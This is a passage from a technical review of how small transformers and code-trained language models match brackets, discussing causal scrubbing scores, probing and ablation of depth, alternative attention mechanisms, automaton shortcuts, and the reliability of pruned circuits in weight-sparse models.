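| Totals head, layer 2 | equal totals |)( |
| Totals head, layer 3 | equal totals | )()( |
| Depth head | passes the depth check |)) |
| Everything else | nothing | (((( |

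None of these four strings is balanced, but the hypothesis predicts that the network will answer "balanced". The researchers repeated this for 2,000 reference strings and measured the average *loss*, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability. They converted the loss into a percentage recovered, where 100% is the unaltered network's loss of 0.0003 and 0% is the loss of 4.30 after shuffling its answers among the strings.

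| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads report the totals and depth checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Same, but the totals check also requires "(" at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Revised version, plus how the totals heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| Revised version, plus how the depth head gets its information | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| Same, with corrected proportions | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
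| Details for all three heads | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

### How the hypothesis changed

The first version did much worse on balanced strings, with a loss of 1.31, than on unbalanced ones, with a loss of 0.25. This is because strings like ")()(" in the example have equal totals but begin with a closing bracket, which the totals heads treat as a sign of imbalance. Adding a condition on the first bracket to the totals check ruled out such draws and reduced the loss on balanced strings to 0.65.

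The researchers knew about the extra condition from earlier work on the network, and plots of the heads' outputs showed it clearly. No one could have deduced it from the task, because any string that starts with ")" also fails one of the other two checks. A score of 88% would not have shown that something was missing either.

The next claim was that the totals heads depend only on the first bracket and on the averaging head's output at that position. This version scored 88%. When the researchers instead took the averaging head's output from a random string, which removes the count from this pathway, the score was still 84%. Including the count in the hypothesis therefore raised the score by only four points.

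They also tested how the averaging head represents the proportion. Opening and closing brackets contribute vectors that point in almost exactly opposite directions, so the output should move along a line as the proportion changes. Replacing everything in the output except its predicted position on this line left the score at 88%.

The depth head was harder to explain. Its test draws a separate string for each of up to 40 positions, and a sign of imbalance at any one of them can make the network answer "unbalanced". The loss on balanced strings rose to 3.61. Part of the problem was that the averaging head also gives some attention to brackets before the current position. The researchers therefore replaced the original proportion with

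b · (proportion before the position) + (1 − b) · (proportion from the position onwards)

where b is the share of attention that goes to the earlier brackets. This raised the score from 77% to 84%.

The revised algorithm still classifies every string correctly. If the totals are equal, the proportion in one part of the string can exceed 0.5 only if the proportion in the other part is below 0.5. The averaging head gives each later bracket more weight than each earlier one, so the corrected proportion exceeds 0.5 exactly when the original one does. If the totals are unequal, the string fails the totals check whatever the result of the depth check.

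### What the score means

The full hypothesis scored 72%, but one of the researchers later pointed out that a constant guess would have a lower loss. A model that ignored the string and always gave a 26% chance of "balanced" would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed network's 1.22. On Redwood Research's scale, this guess would recover about 87% of the loss, and only the 93% result is clearly better than that.

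High scores are so easy to get on this scale because the original network is extremely confident. Shuffling its answers makes about 38% of them wrong, and each wrong answer adds about 11 to the total loss, so almost any cautious guess looks good by comparison. The same confidence makes the scrubbed network look bad next to a constant guess, since its mistakes also add a lot of loss. The researcher who raised the problem expected the scrubbed network to do much better than a constant guess once its probabilities were rescaled, but reported no test of this. Accuracy gives this view some support, since the scrubbed network got 82% of answers right, while always answering "unbalanced" would get 74%.

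A more specific hypothesis can also score higher for the wrong reason. When the researchers divided the depth head's input at each position into several parts and drew each from a different string, the score rose from 77% to 84%, even without the corrected proportions. More replacements should make the test harder, but mixing the parts seems to have weakened misleading signals that would have been strong if they had all come from one string. Redwood Research considers the improvement unjustified and suggests letting an adversary choose which parts to draw from the same string.

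A few months after publication, one of the authors wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores. They thought such explanations might be good enough for practical purposes, or might be too incomplete to be useful. They proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the network. In a later review, an author still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but wrote that the disappointing results had led the team to give up interpretability research.

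The 93% score and the separate plots of the heads give good evidence that, in the balance classifier, some heads mainly signal the totals and another mainly signals the result of the depth check. The plots also show that this separation is imperfect. For example, the layer-3 totals head often gives a negative signal for strings that fail only the depth check. The evidence for the full chain of computation from the brackets to the answer is weaker.

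### Reading depth, distance and the stack top

With several bracket types, depth no longer determines the answer. Sharma and colleagues therefore compared depth, distance and the stack top as variables in two-layer, one-head transformers. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Their base language was Dyck-(20,10), and they also trained networks on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and 18 levels of nesting.

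These are the probe results for the base network with 64 dimensions. The first two rows give the correlation between the predicted and true values, and the last row gives the accuracy of a probe for the type of the top bracket. "Longer" and "deeper" refer to strings that are longer or deeper than those used to train the probe.

| Variable | Similar strings | Longer strings | Deeper strings |
|---|---|---|---|
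| Depth | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Distance | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Stack top | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sharma and colleagues describe all three as decodable, but even on similar strings, the distance probe's squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average distance. The depth probe explained 44% of the variance on similar strings and did worse than guessing the average on longer or deeper ones. In the harder languages, the depth probe explained 71% to 89% of the variance on similar strings.

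The stack top is also visible in the attention pattern. The first layer spreads its attention widely, while the second gives about 98% or more of its attention to the top bracket. Equal attention would give that bracket less than 2%.

### Cutting the connection to the stack top

As described earlier, blocking this connection lowered accuracy on long-distance closing brackets by 0.967. That figure is an average over the harder languages, and the separate results are more informative when set beside the accuracy of guessing a type at random:

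| Language | Before | After cutting the connection | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Accuracy falls almost exactly to chance, so these networks appear to have no other route for the bracket's type to reach the prediction. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with random connections, where the drop was 0.014. About 98% of the attention is on the stack top, so a random connection usually carries almost none, and cutting it could have little effect.

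The patching experiment described earlier also places the retrieval in the second layer's attention. Restoring activations at positions near the prediction, rather than at the prediction itself, had almost no effect. But the experiment changed a bracket's type, which does not affect depth, so it could not show whether the network uses depth to find the bracket.

A network with the same architecture learned subject–verb agreement in simple template sentences with up to three distracting nouns between the subject and the verb. In three of four training runs, cutting the second layer's connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy from about 99% to about 50%, which is chance for a choice between singular and plural. In the fourth run, the researchers had to cut the connection in both layers.

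### Removing depth and distance

Removing the depth direction caused no drop in accuracy in the harder languages. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed between 2 and 64 dimensions from the base network's activations and compared the effect with removing equally many random ones:

| Dimensions removed | Drop, distance directions | Drop, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
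| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

(Removing all 64 dimensions deletes the whole vector in both cases, so that result says nothing about distance.)

Removing random directions did far more damage than removing the ones the probe had found. Sharma and colleagues take this as further evidence that the network doesn't use distance for its predictions. The result does suggest that the probe's directions contain little of the information the network uses for its output. But the distance probe was inaccurate, so removing its directions may have left much of the information about distance in place.

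Another of their results casts doubt on the method. They removed the direction that a probe had found for the stack top, and this too had a much smaller effect than cutting the connection. They conclude that the network uses the stack top in its attention and not in the residual stream. However, the retrieved type can only get from the attention head to the output through the residual stream, so the network must use it there, and the ablation must have left enough of it behind. Since removing a probe direction can have little effect even when the network uses the variable, the lack of effect for depth is weak evidence that the network doesn't use depth.

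### Depth and distance in the attention scores

An experiment in the paper's appendix limits the claim further. Sharma and colleagues translated the probes' directions into the query and key spaces, removed them there, and recomputed the attention. The share going to the stack top fell by 0.78 with 8 dimensions removed, 0.82 with 16 and 0.89 with 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also had a strong effect. Keeping only those directions was harmful too, so they are not sufficient to find the stack top.

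Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the information about depth and distance. Depth lookup, the two-layer construction described earlier, would produce the same pattern. Its second layer compares depths to find the right opening bracket and copies that bracket's type. The choice of closing bracket then depends only on the copied type.

This would explain why removing depth from the residual stream had no effect. The probes read the final layer's output, and the ablation seems to have taken place there too, after the attention had already found the bracket. Removing the directions from the queries and keys affects the search for the bracket.

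The experiment still doesn't show that these networks use depth lookup. The paper reports no control in which random directions were removed from the queries and keys, although removing random directions from the residual stream was very damaging. It also doesn't separate depth from distance. An interchange intervention would be a better test. An experimenter could replace the depth in the query at depth 3 with the value for depth 2. If the network uses depth lookup, the head should then attend to the last bracket opened at depth 2, and the network should predict that bracket's partner.

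### Two ablations of depth with opposite results

Removing a single depth direction in Singh's transformers made them fail on almost every Shuffle-6 string. Singh's activations had the same width as those of Sharma and colleagues (64 dimensions in the main comparison), so width alone doesn't explain the difference between their results.

The simplest explanation for the opposite results is that the tasks differ. By the definitions of the languages, the output layer needs the separate depths in Shuffle-k and the type of the top bracket in Dyck-k. Whether this fully explains the results is untested, because the experiments also differed in the number of layers, the training and the method used to find the directions.

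The scoring may also matter. Singh counted a prediction as correct only if it included exactly the legal next symbols, while Sharma and colleagues scored only the choice of closing bracket. In Dyck-(20,10), depth determines whether another opening bracket is allowed and whether the string may end. A network could use depth for both decisions without affecting its closing-bracket score. Sharma and colleagues could have checked this by measuring how often the ablated network predicted an eleventh level of nesting, but they report no such measurement.

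Researchers have partly tested whether the location of an intervention matters. Singh edited the final activations, and Sharma and colleagues seem to have edited a similarly late point in their main experiment, so the difference between the two studies probably isn't due to early versus late edits. But location clearly matters within the Dyck networks, since removing the directions from the queries and keys disrupted attention, while removing them from the residual stream did little. The corresponding experiment on Shuffle-k, which Singh lists as future work, would remove depth before the end of the network and let the remaining steps run.

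A third possibility is that the network stores depth redundantly. Suppose an activation vector stores the depth y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The network then fails if its output layer reads the first copy, even though the depth is still available, but its output does not change if that layer reads the second copy, even though the network depends on depth. The same ablation can therefore produce either of the two published results.

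*Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this example and finds a similar redundancy in real networks. Its four-layer transformers, LSTMs and other models learned to output the nesting depth itself, up to 10. Removing one probe direction reduced their accuracy on this task by nearly a third, but a new probe trained on the altered activations could read the depth as well as before. A large drop after such an ablation therefore shows that the network is sensitive to that direction, but the information may still be present.

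Neither Singh nor Sharma and colleagues report training a new probe after the ablation, so redundancy remains untested in their networks. The collapse on Shuffle-6 doesn't rule out a backup copy, because the fixed output layer could not have switched to it.

*Refit the Probe* recommends more thorough removal. The experimenter trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. The experimenter then removes all these directions while the network runs and compares the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. In two pretrained models, removing the probe directions reduced relative accuracy by 0.71 and 0.89, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 0.03. In one case, removing a single direction had earlier reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. Repeated probing still misses information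 that only a nonlinear probe could read.

A fairer way to compare the two languages would be to train identical two-layer networks on the same Dyck-2 strings, one to predict the next symbols that Dyck-2 allows and the other to predict those that Shuffle-2 allows, as Suzgun and colleagues did with LSTMs. The experimenter would then remove all linearly readable depth information, either before or after the second layer's attention, and check the removal with a new probe. If the task explains the difference, removal after the attention should harm the Shuffle-2 network's choice of closing brackets but not the Dyck-2 network's. If the Dyck-2 network uses depth lookup, removal before the attention should harm its choice of closing brackets too.

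## Why the same task can be solved by different mechanisms

Sharma and colleagues' transformers put about 98% of their second-layer attention on the stack top and lost the information about the bracket's type when the experimenters cut that connection. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a transformer can close brackets correctly without this kind of attention. They also trained networks whose attention mostly looked quite different from this.

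### Matched pairs must cancel

Wen and colleagues study two-layer transformers on Dyck-(k,D). They assume a *minimal first layer*, whose output for each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and depth. The second layer computes an attention-weighted sum of these outputs and rescales it to a fixed length.

The main result is a *balance condition*. Once a bracket and its partner have both appeared, they no longer affect what may come next, so their contributions to the second layer's attention output must cancel. Suppose a closing bracket gives an earlier "[" twice as much attention as it gives the matching "]". Their contributions cancel if the vector that "]" contributes is −2 times the one that "[" contributes. These vectors don't depend on which bracket is attending, so every closing bracket must attend to the pair in the same two-to-one ratio.

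The proof resembles the pumping lemma of automata theory, which repeats part of a string to show what a machine can't keep track of:

1. Take a string that ends in a closing bracket but still has an open one, such as "([]". Let v be its attention output before rescaling.
2. Insert the same matched pair β times. The correct closing bracket doesn't change.
3. If each pair contributes s, the attention output is now v + βs.
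4. If s is not zero, this sum points almost exactly along s when β is large, whatever v was. Rescaling removes the length, so only the direction is left.
5. The type of the open bracket was recorded only in v, so the network can no longer tell whether to close with ")" or "]". A network that is right at every length must therefore have s = 0.

For example, let v be (1, 0) when the open bracket is round and (0, 1) when it is square, and let s be (0.1, 0.1). The two outputs are 90 degrees apart with no extra pairs, 37 degrees apart with ten, and 0.6 degrees apart with a thousand.

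The proof also assumes that every bracket contributes something to the attention output and that the rescaling works no matter how small the vector is. A second theorem covers networks that are nearly perfect on strings of length N. It allows some imbalance, but the amount allowed shrinks as 1/N. It applies only when N is more than eight times the depth limit, so with a depth limit of four, the strings must be longer than 32 symbols.

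### Closing brackets with uniform attention

With a suitable feed-forward step, balance is also sufficient, so many attention patterns can work. In the extreme case, Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can generate Dyck-(k,D) strings of any length with uniform attention, which gives every visible token the same weight, in both layers. The model needs a causal mask and a start token, but no position encoding.

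The first layer finds the depth by averaging. The second counts the open brackets of each type at each depth, the alternative to lookup mentioned earlier, and stores each count along its own direction. On "[]([]" the result, before dividing by the length, is:

| Direction | Contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Square, depth 1 | +1 from the first "[", −1 from its partner | 0 |
| Round, depth 1 | +1 from "(" | 1 |
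| Square, depth 2 | +1 from the second "[", −1 from its partner | 0 |

The current depth is 1, and the only bracket left at that depth is round, so the network predicts ")". The attention output contains the whole stack, whereas depth lookup fetches only the top, so the feed-forward step has to pick out the entry for the current depth. In the proof, this step has six layers, compared with two in an ordinary transformer, so it does much of the computation that attention does in depth lookup. Still, networks that Wen and colleagues trained with uniform attention were more than 99% accurate.

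### Attention in trained networks

A network could have many solutions available and still learn the same one every time. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on Dyck-(2,4) strings of fewer than 28 symbols. All of them chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on similar strings. The researchers then compared the second-layer attention of 40 networks with different random starting weights, all reading "]](((())))". The *variation* between two networks is the sum of the squared differences between their attention weights:

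| Networks | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Position encoding that rises steadily along the string | 2.20 |
| No position encoding | 2.27 |
| Minimal first layer | 0.24 |
| Randomly generated attention patterns | 2.85 |

Wen and colleagues point out that the first two figures are close to the one for random patterns, but the differences between heads may still be small. If two heads each put all their weight on one token, they differ by 2 wherever they choose different tokens, so a variation of 2.2 could come from heads that disagree at only one position in the string. Trained networks can also differ more than random patterns do. In further experiments with a slightly different design, their second layers differed by 5 to 9, compared with 3.33 for random patterns.

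Some of the variation may not matter for the task, because the network needs to look back for a bracket at only 6 of the 16 positions in the test string. At the others, either the network has just read an opening bracket, which determines the type to close, or no bracket is open. The plots of individual attention patterns are therefore better evidence than the variation score, and the typical patterns don't match stack-top attention. But Wen and colleagues don't report how often the highest weight falls on the stack top, the measure Ebrahimi and colleagues used.

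The networks with a minimal first layer agreed with one another much more closely, but most of their plotted patterns were not stack-like. They could hardly have been, because this kind of first layer passes on no positions, so the second layer must give the same score to any two opening brackets of the same type and depth. In "()([]", for example, it can't score the second "(" higher than the first. The networks with an ordinary first layer are therefore a fairer test of whether training leads to stack-top attention.

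Wen and colleagues also tried to make the networks more balanced. They placed up to four nested pairs in front of a training string and penalised any change this caused in the network's outputs on the original string. This reduced the imbalance and improved accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, about 16 times the training length. The result fits the theory, but the penalty also trains the network directly to ignore completed pairs, which would probably help whatever its mechanism. In a separate experiment on unfinished strings, the penalty helped again, but imbalance no longer predicted which networks would do well on long strings.

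An attention pattern that looks easy to interpret can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to copy bracket strings, a task that doesn't require moving information between positions. One layer still attended specifically to closing brackets, so someone who saw only that pattern might have concluded that the network was matching brackets.

### Why other studies found stack-top attention

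Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, also trained two-layer, one-head transformers, but on Dyck-(20,10), and found clear stack-top attention. Their networks resemble depth lookup in detail. The first layer attends broadly. In the second, the direction of the key and query vectors reflects the depth, and their length increases with position. The three studies differ in several ways at once:

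| | Ebrahimi and colleagues | Friedman and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket types | 1 to 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Depth limit | none | 10 | 4 |
| Training strings | 2–50 symbols | up to 512 symbols | under 28 symbols |
| Heads per layer | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Width | 256 | 32 | usually 50 |
| Start token | with and without | yes | yes |
| Training target | all legal next symbols | the actual next symbol | the actual next symbol |
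| Second-layer attention | on the stack top in at least one head, if there is a start token | on the stack top | varied |

The start token is the only factor that made the difference within a single study, Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment on Dyck-2. But Wen and colleagues' networks also had a start token, so the token alone isn't enough to produce the pattern. Wen and colleagues compared networks with and without a position encoding, and the attention varied about equally in both. They did not test learned position vectors, which Friedman and colleagues used.

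The number of bracket types can't be the whole explanation, because Ebrahimi and colleagues found stack-top attention with two types. Wen and colleagues raised the number of types only from two to three, and the depth limit from four to eight, and the attention still varied widely. No experiment has isolated the effect of the number of heads, the length of the training strings or the training target.

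The size of the network relative to the language may affect which mechanism it learns. For Dyck-(2,4), the uniform-attention construction needs 8 directions, which fit easily into 50 dimensions. For Dyck-(20,10), it needs 200, far more than the 32 dimensions of Friedman and colleagues' networks. Even a five-bit code for the type at each depth would need 50. Depth lookup needs much less space because it fetches one bracket at a time, so a narrow network trained on many bracket types may have fewer alternatives to depth lookup. Training networks of several widths on both languages, with everything else unchanged, would test this.

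### Simplified models that fail on new strings

Even where the mechanism looks clear, a simplified account of it can make wrong predictions. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention, ran the altered network, and checked whether it still gave the same answers as the original. They used four test sets of 20,000 strings each and scored closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners:

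| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structure | only the types of the brackets | 100% |
| Unseen structure, up to 32 symbols | the order of opening and closing brackets | almost 100% |
| Unseen structure, over 32 symbols | the same, in longer strings | almost 100% |
| Unseen depth | nesting beyond the training limit of 10 | about 75% |

One simplification kept only the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, a common way of plotting a network's activations. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on seen structures. On unseen structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Replacing each key and query with the centre of its nearest cluster, much as researchers did to extract finite-state machines from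 recurrent networks, caused a similar problem.

The simplified attention seems to have kept a coarse version of the depth. It still distinguished odd depths from even ones, but it often chose a bracket whose depth was off by an even number. That may be enough to find the right bracket in strings that are short and familiar. With eight dimensions, the simplified network also failed at depths 11 and 12 in some cases where the original succeeded. Friedman and colleagues had chosen the directions using strings no deeper than 10, so they could easily have missed directions that matter only at greater depths.

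In a third simplification, Friedman and colleagues moved all the attention to the token with the highest score. The simplified network closely matched the original on the first three test sets but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but spread too much attention over others. In such a case, "the network attends to the stack top" is a correct description but leads to a wrong prediction of the network's output.

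### Automata without one state per step

Under the usual automaton hypothesis, a network has a state after each symbol and uses it to compute the next state. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a transformer can produce the right state at every position without computing each state from the one before. The paper defines a *shortcut* as a solution whose number of layers grows more slowly than the length of the string.

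One general shortcut combines the effects of symbols instead of tracking a state. Take a small counter that runs from 0 to 2 and stays put if a symbol would push it past either end. On "up, up, up, down" the network can first combine neighbouring symbols and then combine the results:

| Symbols | From 0 | From 1 | From 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: up, up | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 and 4: up, down | 0 | 1 | 1 |
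| All four | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each round doubles the number of symbols covered, so 100 symbols take 7 rounds instead of 100 steps. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can do this for every finite-state machine. For many machines, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. The small counter needs only two layers, however many states it has, because attention can find where the count last reached its minimum or maximum.

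A single transformer layer can compute parity. The attention counts the 1s by averaging, and the feed-forward step computes whether the count is odd or even. The textbook automaton for parity has two states, but the network's intermediate variable is a count that can range from 0 to 100 on a string of 100 symbols.

Such a network can fail a test that looks for one state per step, as Grant and colleagues' transformers did. In the four-symbol example, position 4 never uses the state at position 3, so swapping that state won't change the answer, even though the network computes exactly what the machine does.

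Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 finite-state machines, using strings of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs was more than 99% accurate on similar strings. They don't claim the networks use the constructions in their proofs, and they examined only a few attention patterns. On a task like the small counter, some heads spread their attention evenly and others picked out the places where the count had reached its minimum or maximum, much as in the two-layer construction.

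The networks' mistakes also suggest shortcuts. In training, each symbol of the parity strings was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so only about one string in a thousand contained more than 65 ones. When the researchers changed the proportion of ones, the transformers became less accurate, especially on strings with unusual counts, while an LSTM stayed perfect. Unlike a two-state machine, a network that has to learn separately whether each count is odd or even would have this weakness.

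### Two mechanisms from one training set

Different mechanisms can arise even when the network and the training examples are the same. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to work out the order of three or five objects after up to 100 rearrangements. They found two kinds of solution, sometimes in training runs that differed only in the order of the examples.

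Some models combined longer and longer blocks of rearrangements, as in the shortcut above. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half the possible orders, and then found the rest by combining blocks. Several kinds of evidence separated the two groups:

| Evidence | Blocks only | Odd or even first |
|---|---|---|
| A linear probe for odd or even | fails, or works only in the last layer | works from the early or middle layers |
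| Heads that attend to rearrangements with an odd number of swaps | none found | in early layers |
| Longer strings | the full order and its parity fail at the same length | parity remains correct for longer |

Activation patching agreed with the probes. Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement, then restored the original activations for everything up to a chosen position in one layer. The stretch they had to restore to recover the answer grew exponentially in later layers, as block combination predicts. In the models that started with parity, restoring a shorter stretch often recovered everything except whether the order was odd or even. Neither group appeared to update the state one step at a time. Li and colleagues caution that a model using either mechanism must pass the tests for that mechanism, but passing them doesn't prove that the model uses it. The models may have been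 doing something more complicated.

Pythia models usually learned block combination if they had already been trained on text, and the parity method if they had not. Training a pretrained model on parity before the task consistently made it learn the parity method instead.

### From single components to whole networks

Wen and colleagues criticize what they call myopic methods, which examine one attention pattern or one weight matrix at a time. They write that their results don't contradict attempts to work out the full circuit of a particular network. Intervening on a component tests how the rest of the network uses it, which its attention pattern can't show.

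The choice of intervention still matters. Cutting the connection to the stack top would also disable the uniform-attention network, because its total would no longer include the open bracket. A better test is to cut the connection to one half of a completed pair at the current depth. In "[]([]", cutting the connection to the first "]" would leave an unmatched "[" at depth 1 alongside the "(", so the uniform-attention network could no longer determine which to close. A network that attends only to the stack top would be unaffected. Sharma and colleagues' networks focus so sharply on one bracket that they are very unlikely to use uniform attention, but this test would be useful for networks like Wen and colleagues'.

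Interventions do not guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network that computes whether exactly one of two inputs is on, using two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network was small enough to check every group of neurons. Two incompatible algorithms passed every interchange intervention, so more tests of the same kind would not have settled which one was right. Each algorithm could also be placed in several parts of the network.

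Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask the narrower question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To estimate this, they make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's internal activations are more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if the network's own variants are closer half the time, as expected by chance, and 0 if they are always closer.

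Sun and Toneva tested the score on transformers whose algorithms they had written by hand. The task was to decide whether ten numbers were a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four of the programs sorted the numbers and two looked for duplicates by counting. Pairs of networks running the same program scored high. Different sorting programs averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting programs, so the score also reflected whether different programs used a similar approach.

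Sun and Toneva haven't applied the method to networks trained on bracket languages. The method could show whether Wen and colleagues' 40 networks differ in mechanism or only in their attention patterns, but researchers would first have to identify which parts of each network don't matter for closing brackets.

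## Bracket matching in language models trained on code and text

Most of the networks described so far were trained only on brackets, counting or similar small tasks. A language model learns to close brackets while it learns to predict all kinds of code and text, so its mechanism for closing brackets may share parts with the mechanisms for many other skills. Researchers have described this mechanism as an average over the context, a vote among components, some more reliable than others, and an encoding of the stack.

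### A Python model with few connections

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes computations hard to trace. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest entries in each weight matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

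One of their 20 test tasks is to close a Python list. After "values = [5, 3" the model should predict "]", and after "values = 5, 3" it should predict "", which is a single token. To find the part of the model responsible, the researchers froze as many nodes as they could at their average values. A node here is a single neuron or a single channel, meaning one coordinate of the residual stream or of an attention head. They kept the smallest set of nodes with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They then simplified the result by hand and arrived at three steps:

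1. **Detect.** The token "[" writes to three channels of the residual stream. An attention head in layer 2 adds these together into one value, which is active at every opening bracket.
2. **Average.** The head's query is almost zero, so it gives every token the same weight. Its output, which the researchers call the nesting depth, is proportional to the share of opening brackets in the context.
3. **Threshold.** A head in layer 4 uses this output as its query. The head also has an *attention sink*, a learned term that absorbs the attention unless some token scores high enough. Only a strong depth signal overcomes the sink, and the head then raises the score of "]]".

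This count is cruder than the averaging in small transformers trained on brackets. Those networks subtract closing brackets and can use the start marker to correct for the string's length, but the Python circuit, as the researchers describe it, does neither.

The same paper describes a different mechanism for closing quotation marks, in which an attention head attends to the opening quote and copies its type, much as small transformers copy the type of the bracket on top of the stack. This circuit doesn't need to track nesting depth, because its task never involves more than one open string.

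### Inputs that fool the model

If the model compares an average with a fixed threshold, it should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. (The numbers in this table are only an illustration.)

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] | ] |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] | ]] |
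| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] | ] |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] | ]] |

Both predicted errors occurred. When Gao and colleagues put the comment "# Don't get distracted: [" above a flat list, the model closed the list with "]]". They also tried nested lists of up to about 70 elements. The depth signal shrank as the list grew, and the probability of "]]" fell with it until "]" became more likely. Long lists caused this error in the complete model, the pruned circuit, and ordinary dense models of similar ability.

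The comment example is weak evidence that the model averages. The comment's bracket stays open, so a model with a real stack that didn't recognise comments would also count two open brackets and answer "]]". A better test would put a complete list such as "[1, 2]" in the comment. A stack would be empty again after the list, but a circuit that averages only opening brackets would still wrongly include the list's opening bracket.

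The results on long lists are stronger evidence, because a stack's contents don't fade as a list gets longer. These results are harder to interpret in dense models, because soft attention to one bracket also weakens when there are many other tokens. A dense model that looks up the bracket might therefore fail on long lists too.

### How small the circuit is

The simplified diagram of the bracket circuit, with seven nodes and four connections, makes the circuit look more isolated than it is. The circuit's main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network. The diagram also leaves out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, which have another 1,217 connections. The researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without already having examples of the task.

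Layer 3 is among the parts the researchers left out of the circuit. One of its heads performs essentially the same averaging as the head in layer 2, and the layer also amplifies the depth signal. To compensate for removing it, they scaled up the signal from layer 2. They tested this by replacing layer 3's contribution to the depth channel with a multiple of layer 2's. This increased the model's loss on ordinary code by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the contribution, so the layer 3 head seems to be mostly redundant.

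Gao and colleagues test their circuits in two ways. In the sufficiency test, they freeze each part of the model outside the circuit at its average value, and the model can still do the task. In the necessity test, they freeze only the circuit, and performance drops sharply. Averaged over the tasks, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than equally sufficient circuits from a dense model with the same loss on code.

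Passing the sufficiency test is limited evidence, because the pruning procedure searches for a set of nodes that passes it. The necessity test depends less on the pruning procedure, but it shows only that the nodes matter. A node can matter in the complete model for a different reason than in the pruned one.

### Doubts about pruning

An independent replication in 2026 found evidence of this problem. The researcher trained weight-sparse transformers on short stories and pruned them on three English tasks, such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Sparse models usually did have smaller circuits, which looked easy to interpret. But pruning also found a circuit that predicted "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a task the model had never learned. This circuit was right more than 95% of the time with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real pronoun task.

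Pruning sometimes changed how a mechanism worked. One head attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned model. The pruned circuit worked only because the remaining value channels responded to names and almost nothing else. Other nodes carried different information before and after pruning.

Pruned circuits could also generalise differently from the original model. In one task, the pronoun had to match the gender of the first of two names, and the examples used for pruning always paired a man with a woman. A circuit could therefore succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second name. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, but many of those produced circuits that were almost always wrong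 on the new sentences.

The replication did not include brackets, and it froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have given more faithful ones. The criticism concerns the pruning method and doesn't settle whether sparse training itself makes models easier to understand.

Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits do not meet the standard of causal scrubbing. They argued that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than they help, so freezing nodes is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. The nonsense task is a counterexample because pruning selects the rare combinations of frozen nodes that help. One proposed remedy is to freeze random or deliberately unhelpful subsets of the other nodes, so that errors are less likely to cancel in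 the circuit's favour.

The change in attention is the finding most relevant to the bracket circuit, because the circuit's second step also depends on equal attention. If pruning had produced the equal attention, the averaging account would describe only the pruned model. The results on long lists are good evidence against this, because the complete model failed on them as the account predicted, whereas predictions based on many of the pronoun circuits were wrong about their model. The long-list results don't show that the rest of the bracket circuit is complete.

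### Reliable and unreliable components

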